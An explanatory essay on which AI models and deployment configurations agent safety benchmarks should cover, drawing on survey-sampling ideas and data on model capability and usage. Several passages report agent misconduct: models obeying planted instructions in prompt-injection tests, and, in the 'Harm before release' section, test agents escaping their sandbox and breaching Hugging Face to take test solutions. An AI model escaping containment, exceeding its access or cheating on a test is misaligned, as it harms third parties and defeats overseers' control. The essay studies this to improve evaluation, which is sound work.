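# Which models and deployments should agent safety benchmarks represent?

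## What an agent safety benchmark measures, and on which systems

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a large language model, that uses tools to act on someone's behalf, for example by running code, editing files, browsing the web or sending messages. An agent safety benchmark is a standard test of how often agents do harm while they work. Its makers write tasks that contain a hazard, run agents on them, and count the runs in which the agent does the unsafe thing. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) found two such benchmarks from 2023 and forty in all by March 2026. Readers take the results as evidence about AI agents in general, although each benchmark covers only a handful of systems. Benchmark papers seldom discuss which systems they should cover.

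A language model by itself only produces text. The software that turns this text into action is called a harness, or a scaffold in some papers. It sends the model its instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model might respond with a command to list the files in a folder. The harness runs the command, adds the result to the record and sends everything back to the model. This loop repeats until the model stops or runs out of steps. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, treats evaluating "an agent" as testing the harness and model together. Deployments also differ in which tools the agent has, what it may do without permission, what standing instructions it follows and whether a person checks its work. A deployment configuration is one model in one harness with one set of these arrangements.

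Besides an agent, a benchmark needs tasks, an environment for the agent to act in, and a scorer. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. Models' output varies, so the same agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, and careful evaluators repeat their runs. The scorer may check the record of what the agent wrote and did, or the state of the environment afterwards, and these can give different results. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent may say it has booked a flight when the database has no reservation. The failure rate is the share of runs that the scorer marks as unsafe.

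*OPENAGENTSAFETY* is a good example, partly because its environment is more realistic than most. Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues (2025) wrote 80 tasks by hand, had GPT-4o vary the social setting of each, and checked all 356 resulting tasks themselves. Each task runs in a sealed-off virtual computer with a command line, a file system, a web browser and local copies of real web services such as GitLab, where programmers store code. The agent can also chat with simulated colleagues and customers. In some tasks the user wants something harmful. In others the user means well but a simulated colleague does not, or nobody means harm but the easy way of doing the job is dangerous. In one task a fired employee asks the agent to make a private code repository public, and several models did so.

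Two scorers judge every run. A script written for the task checks the final state of the computer, for instance whether a protected file is gone. A language model, GPT-4.1, reads the record and decides whether the agent behaved unsafely, even if the attempt failed. GPT-4.1 judged 49% of runs unsafe for Claude Sonnet 4, the lowest rate, and 73% for OpenAI's o3-mini, the highest. The scripts found unsafe outcomes in only 32% of o3-mini's runs, since a failed harmful attempt leaves no trace in the files. In a check on 100 GPT-4o runs, human annotators judged 72% unsafe, and GPT-4.1 judged half as many unsafe.

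The result also depends on the denominator. Vijayvargiya and colleagues count only the runs in which the agent reached the hazard. In 35% to 49% of runs it never did, usually because it got lost on a website or could not log in. They call this share the "failure rate", which differs from the failure rate defined above. Dividing by all runs instead would lower Claude Sonnet 4's figure from 49% to about 30%. Either denominator is defensible. Counting only the runs that reached the hazard shows how an agent behaves once it meets one, while counting all runs shows how often this agent, with its current abilities, does harm on these tasks.

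### How researchers choose the systems now

Benchmark builders choose both the tasks and the systems to test, and they put most of their care into the tasks. Vijayvargiya and colleagues derive their tasks from a taxonomy of eight risk categories and compare the range of tools and user intentions with that of two dozen earlier benchmarks. They cover the choice of systems in one paragraph. They tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4, GPT-4o, GPT-5, o3-mini, and DeepSeek's V3 and R1, all in a single open-source harness, OpenHands. The abstract describes these seven models as "prominent", the account of the experiment as "widely adopted", and the conclusion as "top-performing". These are different criteria and would produce different lists of models. The paper gives no usage figures to support "widely adopted".

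The choice of models is still reasonable, because the panel pairs newer models with their predecessors and includes both models trained to reason at length and models that are not. This makes it useful for comparing kinds of model, but less useful for claims about agents in general.

Other panels are similar. The benchmarks in Li and colleagues' 2026 catalogue range from PsySafe, which tested groups of agents that all ran on GPT-3.5, to Agent-SafetyBench, which tested sixteen agents. Others tested five, eight or thirteen models. For their own experiment, Li and colleagues used twelve models available through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many developers' models, and they state no criterion for choosing them. A convenience panel is a set of models that researchers test because they are at hand, affordable or well known. Such panels also age quickly. None of the seven models in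 OpenAgentSafety is among Li and colleagues' twelve.

The catalogue documents in detail how benchmarks test agents. Li and colleagues sort the forty benchmarks along six axes, including the realism of the environment, the agent's powers and the scoring method. They class 34 of the environments as sandboxes with artificial or restricted tools, four as containers with real software (including OpenAgentSafety), one as an imitation in which a language model simulates the tools, and one as live. In 26 benchmarks the agent has only a fixed, limited set of tools, and 28 use fixed rules for scoring. Twenty-four record only unsafe behaviour and do not measure whether the agent was useful, so an agent that refused everything would score as perfectly safe. Twelve use some version of the attack success rate as their main metric, and only two weight harms by severity.

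Li and colleagues argue that realism raises the measured rates of unsafe behaviour. They compare OpenAgentSafety, which found rates of 50% to 86% on innocent requests, with ToolEmu, where a language model imitates the tools and the rate was 24%. Such an effect is plausible, since an agent that cannot operate its tools cannot do much damage with them. But the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the environment, because the 24% is for the safest agent in ToolEmu, while the 50% to 86% covers a whole panel of agents, and the two benchmarks also differ in tasks, scorers and models.

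Their own experiment, which ran the twelve models on four benchmarks, is better evidence that the choice of test matters. AgentHarm measures whether an agent carries out harmful requests from its user. AgentDojo and InjecAgent plant hostile instructions in material the agent reads, such as emails, and record whether it obeys them. ODCV-Bench gives the agent a performance target that it can most easily reach by breaking a rule. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings from 0 (none) to 1 (identical), was 0.10 across the four benchmarks, which is what unrelated rankings would give. GPT-5.4 had one of the two lowest failure rates on AgentHarm, 4%, but obeyed nearly every planted instruction in AgentDojo. Grok 4.20 had the highest failure rate on AgentHarm, 74%, and the lowest on AgentDojo, 40%.

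The value of W itself deserves some caution. Ten of the eleven models with complete results scored zero on InjecAgent, so that benchmark could hardly rank anything, and with fifty tasks per model the AgentHarm scores have wide margins of error. The reversals of GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 are much too large for such margins to explain. A model has a failure rate on a set of tasks, and it is hard to say what its failure rate would be in the abstract. (The panel of models affects a benchmark's conclusions too.)

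A second review, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), covers 210 AI safety benchmarks of every kind, most of them for chatbots. Of these, 81% test only for risks their makers specified in advance, 79% reduce safety to a pass or a fail, 89% use a fixed set of test data, and 68% consist of single exchanges, which leaves out most of what an agent does. Only 36 distinguish degrees of harm. Yu and colleagues' main criticism is that people read the resulting percentages as probabilities. Estimating real-world risk from a 2% failure rate on a fixed list of prompts also requires knowing how often people send such prompts, to which systems, and with what consequences.

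### The vocabulary of surveys

Survey statisticians have precise terms for this gap. Suppose a polling firm wants to know what share of a town's registered voters favour a new bridge, and it calls people listed in the telephone directory. The registered voters are the target population, the whole group the firm wants to draw a conclusion about. The directory is the sampling frame, the list the firm draws from. The people it reaches are the sample. The frame does not match the population, because some voters have no listed number, some have two, and some numbers belong to people who cannot vote. This mismatch causes coverage error, which the firm cannot reduce by making more calls from the same directory.

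Weighting can correct part of the error. If young voters make up 30% of the electoral roll but 15% of the sample, the firm can give each young respondent a weight of 2, so that their answers count twice. This works only if young voters with listed numbers think like those without. It can't correct for a group with nobody in the sample, because there are no answers to weight.

Total survey error covers everything that can make a survey's figure differ from the truth. The textbook *Survey Methodology*, by Groves and colleagues (2009), presents it as the perspective that unifies the field. A course text on the *Total Survey Error framework* divides the sources of error into measurement and representation. Measurement can fail if, for example, a respondent misunderstands the question or an interviewer records the wrong answer, while representation can fail if the respondents don't represent the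 population being studied.

Agent benchmarks, like surveys, can have problems with both measurement and representation. A scorer that misses half the unsafe runs is a measurement problem. Representation concerns which systems are chosen. If the target population is all agents now at work, but the sampling frame is the list of models on one commercial service, then companies' in-house agents and privately altered open-weight models (models that anyone can download and change) cannot be selected. Benchmarks also have an equivalent of nonresponse, which in polling means that people selected for the survey don't answer. Li and colleagues have no AgentHarm score for Llama 4 Maverick because request limits kept cutting off their runs.

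Evaluators have started to borrow these tools, mostly for measurement and for choosing tasks. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, adapts total survey error into a "total evaluation error" and shows how far results depend on the wording of prompts and on the model that does the judging. On a sample from the general safety benchmark AILuminate, differences between three judge models accounted for 44% of the variance. Messing treats prompts as a sample from all those that might have been written, and classes an agent's harness as one more variation in the prompt. He treats models as fixed, on the ground that analysts usually pick their judge models on purpose and "generally do not seek to generalize to some model population". That seems right as a description of current practice, but it doesn't fit well with the conclusions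 people draw from benchmarks, which are very often about agents as a class.

The same asymmetry appears in *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The notice separates a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. It explains that the second is more uncertain because the benchmark contains only some of those questions. These are two different estimands, the exact quantities a study tries to estimate. NIST illustrates the method on 22 frontier models (those among the most capable at the time), but the notice does not describe a similar step from those 22 to a wider universe of models.

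*Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) argues for probability samples, in which every unit has a known, nonzero chance of selection, and notes that an evaluator can draw one directly from a benchmark's tasks. In the paper's analysis of conversations that users had graded themselves, an estimate that ignored how the graded sample was selected stayed biased as the sample grew, while its error margins shrank around the wrong value. Deployed agents are harder to sample than tasks because the evaluator has a complete list of the tasks, but nobody has one of deployed agents.

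OpenAgentSafety does not state which population of systems it represents. Li and colleagues did not check the other benchmarks in their catalogue for such a statement, so one of the forty may include it. Their proposed minimum reporting standard also omits a target population of systems, although its eight items include the threat model, the realism of the environment and confidence intervals. *AILuminate* (2025) sets its grades "relative to the best accessible AI systems today", which defines the reference point for a grade but not the population that the tested systems represent. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) calls for every benchmark release to declare the languages, jurisdictions and deployment contexts that it does and does not represent. Agent benchmarks could each do this in a few sentences.

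Yu and colleagues come closest to stating fully what a benchmark measures and on which systems, though their demonstration concerns chatbots. They consider the estimated 5.4 million US teenagers who have turned to generative AI for mental-health advice. They multiply each model's shortfall by its platform's reach, 59% for ChatGPT and 3% for Claude, and by how common and how severe each kind of crisis is. In scenarios about suicide attempts, the OpenAI and Anthropic models each gave inadequate replies 12.5% of the time, yet the estimated burden of potential harm was about fourteen times greater for OpenAI's. The inputs are rough, and Yu and colleagues present the result as an illustration of possible exposure, but readers can see what the estimate represents and dispute each factor in it.

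### The quantity to estimate

The same construction works for agents. Number the units in the target population 1, 2, 3 and so on, write fᵢ for the failure rate of unit i and wᵢ for its weight, and let the weights add up to 1. The estimand is then

R = Σᵢ wᵢ fᵢ

that is, each unit's failure rate times its weight, summed over all units. If the weights are shares of all the runs that agents make in a year, R is the chance that a run picked at random from that year is unsafe. With the number of runs in place of the share, the sum is the expected number of unsafe runs.

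Every average over a benchmark's results assigns weights to systems, even if the benchmark's makers didn't think about weights. The plain mean over seven tested models gives each a weight of one seventh and every other system a weight of zero. If a table lists the seven scores without averaging them, readers supply their own weights, which will probably be similar.

Tasks are weighted too, since each fᵢ is an average over situations. In a benchmark of 356 tasks that all count equally, each has a weight of 1/356, however common or rare the situation is in actual work. Yu and colleagues show how much this can matter using WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, in which the prevalence of sexual content is about 6% and that of self-harm is 0.05%. A model that refused both equally often would still expose users to far more sexual content than self-harm content. Weighting systems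 well therefore does not correct for an unrepresentative set of tasks.

A benchmark could represent any of three populations, which differ in their units and weights. If benchmarks should represent the most capable models, the units are the few frontier models of a given date, weighted equally regardless of use. If they should represent the models that people use most, the units are all models used in agents, each weighted by its share of use. If they should represent agents as they actually run, the units are deployment configurations, each weighted by its share of all runs. On that last view, a model's failure rate is only an average over the configurations in which people run it, and a benchmark with one harness and one set of permissions measures the failure rate in just one of them.

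## The case for testing the most capable models

The argument for testing frontier models starts from the worst harms an AI agent could cause, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into a large company's network. Causing these harms takes great skill, and frontier models have the most. Cheaper models and open-weight models will be able to do within months what frontier models can do today. Evaluators can afford to test only a few systems, so they should test frontier models.

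In *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members build frontier models, describes how developers apply this reasoning. Developers mainly assess three dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automated cyberattacks, and autonomous AI research. They usually begin by comparing the new model with older ones. If it scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model the developer already considered safe to release, the biological assessment can often stop there. Otherwise the developer looks for "bottlenecks", skills that experts think would-be attackers lack, such as laboratory technique, and tests whether the model can supply them. In the most demanding assessments, novices attempt much of a simulated attack with and without the model's help.

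Testing frontier models reduces the need to test older ones. If the most capable model cannot do something dangerous, less capable models presumably can't either, so one set of tests covers them all. This works only if the models that rank highest in general capability also rank highest in the dangerous skill.

### Skill, rank and the spread of abilities

Some harms require great skill. One test in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, stalled at about step 11, so it could not have finished the attack even if it had complied with every request.

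Many other harms require only access. An agent with permission to delete a company's files can do so with one short command. This kind of damage depends much more on the agent's permissions than on its skill, so the argument from grave harms isn't a reason to test only frontier models for it.

A model's general capability ranking is also an unreliable guide to its dangerous skills. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on a general index and finds that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 95 days behind the best closed models at its release. When AISI and CAISI, its US counterpart within NIST, tested the same model's hacking ability in July 2026, it scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Extra work can also raise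 an agent's performance well above its model's usual level. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, says in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* that, with additional training and human expertise, the company's agents beat every public hacking benchmark within four weeks.

Even on a general index, the set of frontier models changes quickly. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September 2026 the top four models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used composite of tests, were all closed and the next four were all open-weight. Expanding a panel from the top four to the top eight would have raised its open-weight share from zero to half. In late October, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on that index.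 On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led a related index with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337, a score that no publicly available closed model had reached before September. Which models count as "the frontier" therefore depends on the date, the index and the cut-off rank, and the term is not well defined until all three are fixed.

The claim that abilities spread within months has good support. Raschka measures the lag as the number of days from when a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score to when the open model's weights became public. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 and Amazon's Ergo 175. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November 2026, and 93 days behind a month later because nothing had replaced it. The research group Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months on its own general index for the first part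 of 2026. Its *Open-weight models* also reports a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of furniture assembly, and six to seven months on hacking.

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking vary with the tests used. AISI found a lag of four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put the model about six months behind in general but only four months behind on hacking, whereas Epoch AI reports a longer lag on hacking than in general. AISI warns that its result cannot predict whether open-weight models will repeat the unusually large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. All these lags are measured from publicly available models, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier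 in private.

Open-weight models can catch up with frontier models in ability without matching their safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks that the safety nonprofit SaferAI gave it in offensive hacking and in biology with possible military use. AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of open-weight models, and anyone with the weights can often train away the remaining refusals. A frontier model's abilities are therefore a fair forecast of what open-weight models will be able to do some months later, but its refusals are of little use in predicting whether those models will refuse.

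Testing budgets are limited. Some outside testers now get days instead of weeks with a new model before its release, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. They often share a single connection with a usage cap. Tests also become less useful as models improve, and replacing them is expensive. The evaluation company EquiStamp considered building a harder hacking benchmark from unpublished software flaws and found that a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000.

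But a small budget is not by itself a reason to test frontier models, because they cost more to run. AISI estimates that, at list prices, one long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. One Opus run therefore cost as much as about 71 DeepSeek runs. An evaluator who wants to know how often agents in general do harm might well learn more from the cheaper runs, depending on how many agents use cheaper models.

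### How business surveys leave out small firms

Survey statisticians use a similar method, called cut-off sampling, in which they measure the largest firms and deliberately leave out those below some size. For its monthly survey, for example, Statistics Canada excludes the establishments that make up the bottom 2% of manufacturing shipments in each province. *A Framework for Cut-off Sampling in Business Survey Design* (Benedetti, Bee and Espa, 2010) describes the general version, in which the survey takes all of the largest firms, a random sample of the middle ones and none of the smallest.

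Leaving small firms out of a survey makes sense when a few large firms account for most of the total. Small firms are numerous and expensive to keep track of, and they often fail to reply. Excluding them lets the survey spend its money on the large ones. But it also causes coverage error, which biases the result however many firms the survey measures. Benedetti and colleagues therefore judge a cut-off by its mean squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias. A cut-off is worthwhile if it lowers the variance by more than it raises the squared bias.

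The bias is easy to write down for agents. Let q be the share of all runs that belong to the systems a benchmark leaves out, f_T the failure rate of the tested systems and f_O the failure rate of the omitted ones. The failure rate over all runs is

R = (1 − q) f_T + q f_O

and anyone who reports f_T as the rate for all agents makes an error of

f_T − R = q (f_T − f_O).

The error is small if the omitted systems account for few runs or if they fail about as often as the tested ones. If q is 2%, as in the Canadian survey, even a gap of 50 percentage points between the two failure rates changes the result by only one point. A gap of 10 points changes it by eight points if q is 80%.

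Statisticians can reduce the bias by estimating the missing part. Benedetti and colleagues scale up the measured total using the omitted firms' share in an earlier census, so the remaining bias depends on how much that share has changed. In *Cut-off Sampling and Estimation*, Elisson and Elvers (2001) used Swedish data to estimate the turnover of firms with 10 to 19 employees from that of firms with 20 to 49, assuming equal turnover per employee, and checked the results against tax records. In the motor industry, the small firms had only 0.5% of the turnover, so an 8% error in their estimate changed the industry's total by just 0.04%. In the leather industry, they had 20%, and a 45% error put the total off by 9%.

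Elisson and Elvers also warn that the measure of size must be chosen carefully. Some firms in the Swedish register had no employees but as much turnover as a firm with 500, often because of a recent reorganisation. A cut-off based on employees would drop them despite their turnover. A cut-off based on capability has the same problem if the aim is to estimate how often deployed agents do harm, because a cheap model of modest ability may do an enormous share of the work. For a frontier panel to be as safe a shortcut as the Canadian cut-off, frontier models would need to account for about 98% of the total being estimated. That is hardly plausible if the total is the number of runs. It might be true if the total is harm, provided that severe harms are weighted heavily enough and only frontier models can cause the gravest ones.

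To estimate the missing part, an evaluator would also need some information about the omitted models. Sweden has this information for its small firms in tax records. The nearest equivalent for agents would be to run a few of the cheaper systems on the same tasks, as in Benedetti and colleagues' middle group.

### Harm before release

The public may not have access to the most capable models at any given date. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers. OpenAI (2026) reports that it was measuring how well its models could hack, and that it had reduced their tendency to refuse and turned off the filters used in its products. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. They escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions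 to the test, and took them from its production database. Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity. OpenAI says it never intended to release the prototype, and has since deactivated it.

A day before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, it described a separate incident in which an unreleased model escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, concluded that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm" and that a misaligned model would already do damage during training or internal tests.

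The breach is strong evidence for giving frontier models special attention. A benchmark that weights models by public use would give the prototype no weight, even though it took part in one of the most serious incidents known. An ordinary frontier benchmark would also miss the prototype, because outside researchers can usually test only publicly released models. Companies decide whether to give them earlier access. Release can also be slow. In June 2026 the US government was still debating how Anthropic should release two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). A panel of the best public models therefore leaves out the most capable models, and the gap in capability is unknown.

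The incident is weaker evidence of how models would behave in ordinary use, because OpenAI had deliberately weakened the frontier model's safeguards and asked for advanced attacks. One breach also isn't enough to calculate a failure rate, since OpenAI has not said how many comparable test runs ended without one.

### Safety and inability

The main objection to frontier testing is that more capable models are neither consistently safer nor consistently more dangerous. If either pattern held, a result at the frontier would at least limit how safe or how dangerous the other models could be. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the ranking of models changed completely from one benchmark to the next, which already makes both patterns doubtful.

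Weak models can look safe when they are merely unable to act. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates safety from inability in agents that operate a phone. Tang and colleagues collected 700 risky moments from real phone interactions across more than 130 apps. In one, the user has asked the agent to download a song, and the screen demands a paid subscription. The safe action is to ask the user before paying, and the unsafe action is to tap the subscribe button. An agent might also tap somewhere irrelevant, which costs the user nothing but shows no judgement. The researchers give each agent the request, the recent history and the current screen, then sort its next action into one of these three classes.

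They also measured how well each agent does ordinary phone tasks. The figures below are percentages. The last column gives the share of safe actions among those that were either safe or unsafe.

| Model | Ordinary tasks | Safe | Unsafe | Nothing useful | Safe when it acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.9 | 62.0 | 10.4 | 27.6 | 85.7 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 58.7 | 59.2 | 14.2 | 26.6 | 80.7 |
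| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.0 | 57.9 | 7.9 | 34.2 | 88.0 |
| MobileAgent 3.5 | 52.8 | 15.9 | 34.8 | 49.3 | 31.4 |
| Kimi 2.5 | 48.7 | 37.3 | 24.6 | 38.2 | 60.3 |
| MAI-UI 8B | 48.7 | 17.4 | 28.5 | 54.1 | 37.9 |
| GELab-Zero 4B | 47.9 | 10.5 | 41.5 | 48.0 | 20.2 |
| AutoGLM 9B | 26.7 | 19.0 | 9.5 | 71.5 | 66.7 |

AutoGLM avoided the unsafe action 90.5% of the time, about as often as Gemini and Claude. But it took the safe action only 19% of the time, and mostly did nothing useful. In a second experiment, Tang and colleagues withheld the screenshots from several models on 200 of the moments. The models' average share of unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1%, because they could no longer see what they were doing. A benchmark that counted only harmful outcomes would have scored this as a large improvement in safety.

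Tang and colleagues found that performance on ordinary tasks correlated at 0.906 with the share of moments in which an agent did anything relevant, safe or unsafe. They stress that this measures ability and is "not a safety result". Performance correlated at only 0.239 with safety among relevant actions, and they conclude that general capability cannot replace a safety test.

Eight models are too few to settle the question by correlation, since the 95% confidence interval around 0.239 runs from about −0.56 to 0.81. The result also depends heavily on AutoGLM. Without it, the correlation between capability and relevant action falls to 0.79 and the correlation between capability and safety rises to 0.71, so the more capable of the other seven agents tended to act more safely.

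The comparison of individual models is more convincing. Claude Opus 4.6 and MobileAgent 3.5 did almost equally well on ordinary tasks, although Tang and colleagues allowed Claude a wider margin for misplaced clicks there. When the models took a relevant action at a risky moment, Claude's was safe 88% of the time and MobileAgent's 31%. Much of this gap comes from harmful requests. MobileAgent and the two other specialised phone models with low safety scores, MAI-UI and GELab-Zero, went along with more than two thirds of the instructions they should have refused. Equally skilled models can evidently differ a great deal in what their developers train them to refuse.

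The same table shows how testing only frontier models can skew an estimate. The three models that did best on ordinary tasks took the unsafe action in 10.8% of moments on average, while the other five did so in 27.8%. The average over all eight, weighted equally, is 21.4%, so a benchmark limited to the top three would report about half the true rate for this small population. In other tests the error could go the other way, as GPT-5.4's poor result on AgentDojo suggests. An evaluator who has tested only frontier models cannot tell whether the estimate is too low or too high.

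These results come from single decisions on recorded screens from Chinese Android apps, so the exact percentages may not carry over to agents that work through whole tasks elsewhere. The problem of mistaking inability for safety probably carries over, since many runs in OpenAgentSafety never reached the hazard. This problem also gives some support to the argument for testing the most capable models, because a weak agent is harmless only until someone gives it a better model.

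### Early warning

Defenders of frontier testing can reply that they want to know as early as possible what AI agents have become able to do, not to measure how common unsafe behaviour is. AISI says the lag gives cyber defenders time to prepare before the same abilities become available without safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum likewise confines its report to capability, leaving out the alignment of models and harm after release.

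Let cᵢ be how well system i performs at some dangerous skill. Early warning depends on the largest cᵢ in the population, while how common harm is depends on R, the weighted average of the failure rates fᵢ. Usage weights and weak models don't affect the maximum, but leaving out a strong model can make the measured maximum too low. The omissions that matter for early warning are therefore among the most capable systems, including unreleased models and those unusually good at the skill in question. AISI's choice of open-weight models fits this aim, since it picked GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because each was a candidate for the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out.

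This is a good reply for tests of capability and for some tests of behaviour. Only a very capable agent could have broken into another company to cheat on a test, so the first cases were bound to appear in frontier models, and one case is enough to show that it can happen. But most agent safety benchmarks publish failure rates, and a frontier model's rate reflects its developer's training and safeguards as well as its skill. An open-weight model that reaches the same level of skill four months later may fail far more often, and only testing that model would show it.

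## Weighting models by how much they are used

How much damage a failure-prone open-weight model does depends on how much of the world's agent work it handles. Usage weighting accounts for this by setting each model's weight in R to its share of all agent runs, uᵢ. The usage-weighted failure rate is then Σᵢ uᵢ fᵢ. Suppose three models have 60%, 30% and 10% of the runs and failure rates of 5%, 10% and 40%, respectively. The plain mean of the three rates is 18.3%, but only 10% of runs are unsafe because the model with the highest failure rate has the fewest runs.

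A regulator or insurer planning for the total number of accidents needs the 10% figure. Usage weights also show where an improvement would help most, since cutting fᵢ by one point lowers R by uᵢ points. Cutting the most popular model's rate from 5% to 4% lowers R by 0.6 points, while cutting the least popular model's rate from 40% to 35% lowers it by 0.5. If the three models were weighted equally, the second change would have five times the effect of the first.

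Usage data would matter less if the most capable agents were also the most used. *AgentPulse* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) scored 50 agents on published benchmarks and on public signs of adoption, such as downloads and GitHub stars, and found a rank correlation of only 0.05 between the two. That figure is partly an artefact of missing data, so it should not be relied on. Agents without a published benchmark score received a neutral 0.5, and closed products with no public code or package received zero for adoption. Those closed products included Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which had passed 5 million weekly users by the end of May 2026 (The Next Web, 2026). The missing data also shows how hard it is to observe adoption from outside.

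### Tokens, requests, users and runs

Since fᵢ is a rate per run, the weights should be shares of runs. Companies rarely publish these shares and instead publish figures for tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write), requests, users, revenue or downloads, none of which is proportional to runs.

Tokens are especially misleading for agents, because a harness typically sends the whole record back to the model at every step. If each step adds s tokens to the record, a run of n steps makes n requests and processes about

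s(1 + 2 + … + n) = s·n(n + 1)/2

tokens. That comes to 55s for a run of ten steps and 820s for a run of forty. The longer run makes four times as many requests and uses about fifteen times as many tokens, but it is still one run. (Harnesses that summarise old steps narrow the gap.) Token shares therefore favour models that people use for long jobs. If model i has a share tᵢ of the tokens and averages kᵢ tokens per run, its share of runs is

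uᵢ = (tᵢ/kᵢ) / Σⱼ (tⱼ/kⱼ)

but the usual rankings do not include kᵢ.

A longer run has more chances to go wrong, which is a reasonable argument for weighting models by tokens. But a benchmark that does this should also report failures per million tokens or per step, because multiplying a failure rate per run by a share of tokens gives a number with no clear meaning.

Counting users gives the same weight to someone who starts one agent a week as to someone who starts a hundred. After OpenAI released a new Codex model in February 2026, weekly users more than tripled within about a month while weekly tokens grew fivefold, according to company figures in Fortune (2026). The Next Web points out that OpenAI's user count for its agent products does not measure how many agents are run.

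### What OpenRouter's traffic shows

The most detailed public data on use come from OpenRouter, which logs every request it passes to a model. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed about 100 trillion tokens of this traffic, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025. For each request, they could see the model, the time, the number of tokens read and written, and whether the model called a tool, but not the text. They used billing addresses to determine customers' locations.

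The data on what people used the models for comes from a much smaller sample. OpenRouter ran a text classifier on about 0.25% of prompts, from customers who had agreed to share data in return for lower prices. This group probably has a larger share of hobbyists, and a smaller share of companies with confidential work, than OpenRouter's customers as a whole. The classifier also read only the first 1,000 characters of each prompt. In an agent's request, those characters often come from the harness's standing instructions, so the label may describe the harness better than the task.

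Open-weight models' share of all tokens had grown to about a third by late 2025. Chinese open-weight models averaged 13.0% of all tokens over the year, starting as low as 1.2% and reaching nearly 30% in some weeks. In the classified sample, roleplay accounted for more than half of the tokens that open-weight models processed. Programming's share of all tokens rose from about 11% in early 2025 to more than 50% by the end of the period.

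OpenRouter's data exclude companies' internal systems and models that people host themselves, as Aubakirova and colleagues acknowledge, so their description of OpenRouter as "a representative lens on large-scale LLM usage dynamics" is too generous. They add that small models are the ones people most often host themselves, so total use of small models may have grown even while their share on OpenRouter fell.

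Even within OpenRouter, models get very different weights depending on whether usage is measured by tokens or spending. Aubakirova and colleagues give prices and volumes for several popular models. Per million tokens, customers paid about $1.96 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, $0.39 for a version of DeepSeek V3 and $0.15 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude accounted for 47% of these three models' combined tokens but 87% of the spending, Gemini for 30% of tokens and 4% of spending, and DeepSeek for 23% of tokens and 8% of spending. Suppose, for illustration, that Claude failed in 10% of runs and each of the others in 30%. The average failure rate would be 20.6% weighted by tokens, 12.5% weighted by spending and 23.3% unweighted.

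Token counts and request counts also give different results. OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) uses tokens to rank models, requests to compare developers, and spending to rank the leading models for each task. It warns that token volume is not a count of requests, users or spending. The next table uses a November 2026 copy of the rankings. The middle column gives one week's total tokens for each developer's models in the top ten, and the last gives the developer's share of all text requests in the week beginning 2 November.

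| Developer | Tokens, top-ten models only (trillions) | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 73.7 | 31.8% |
| Tencent | 18.9 | 2.3% |
| Z.ai | 11.9 | 7.4% |
| OpenAI | 11.6 | 19.3% |
| Anthropic | 7.0 | 5.8% |
| Google | none in top ten | 13.6% |
| Mistral | none in top ten | 2.3% |

The middle column understates developers whose traffic is spread over many models, but that can't explain all of the disagreement. Tencent and Mistral had the same share of requests, although Tencent's Hy4 was the second most used model by tokens and no Mistral model came close to the leaders of the top ten. Google had more than a tenth of requests but no model in the token ranking, so a benchmark that chose its panel from that ranking would leave Google out.

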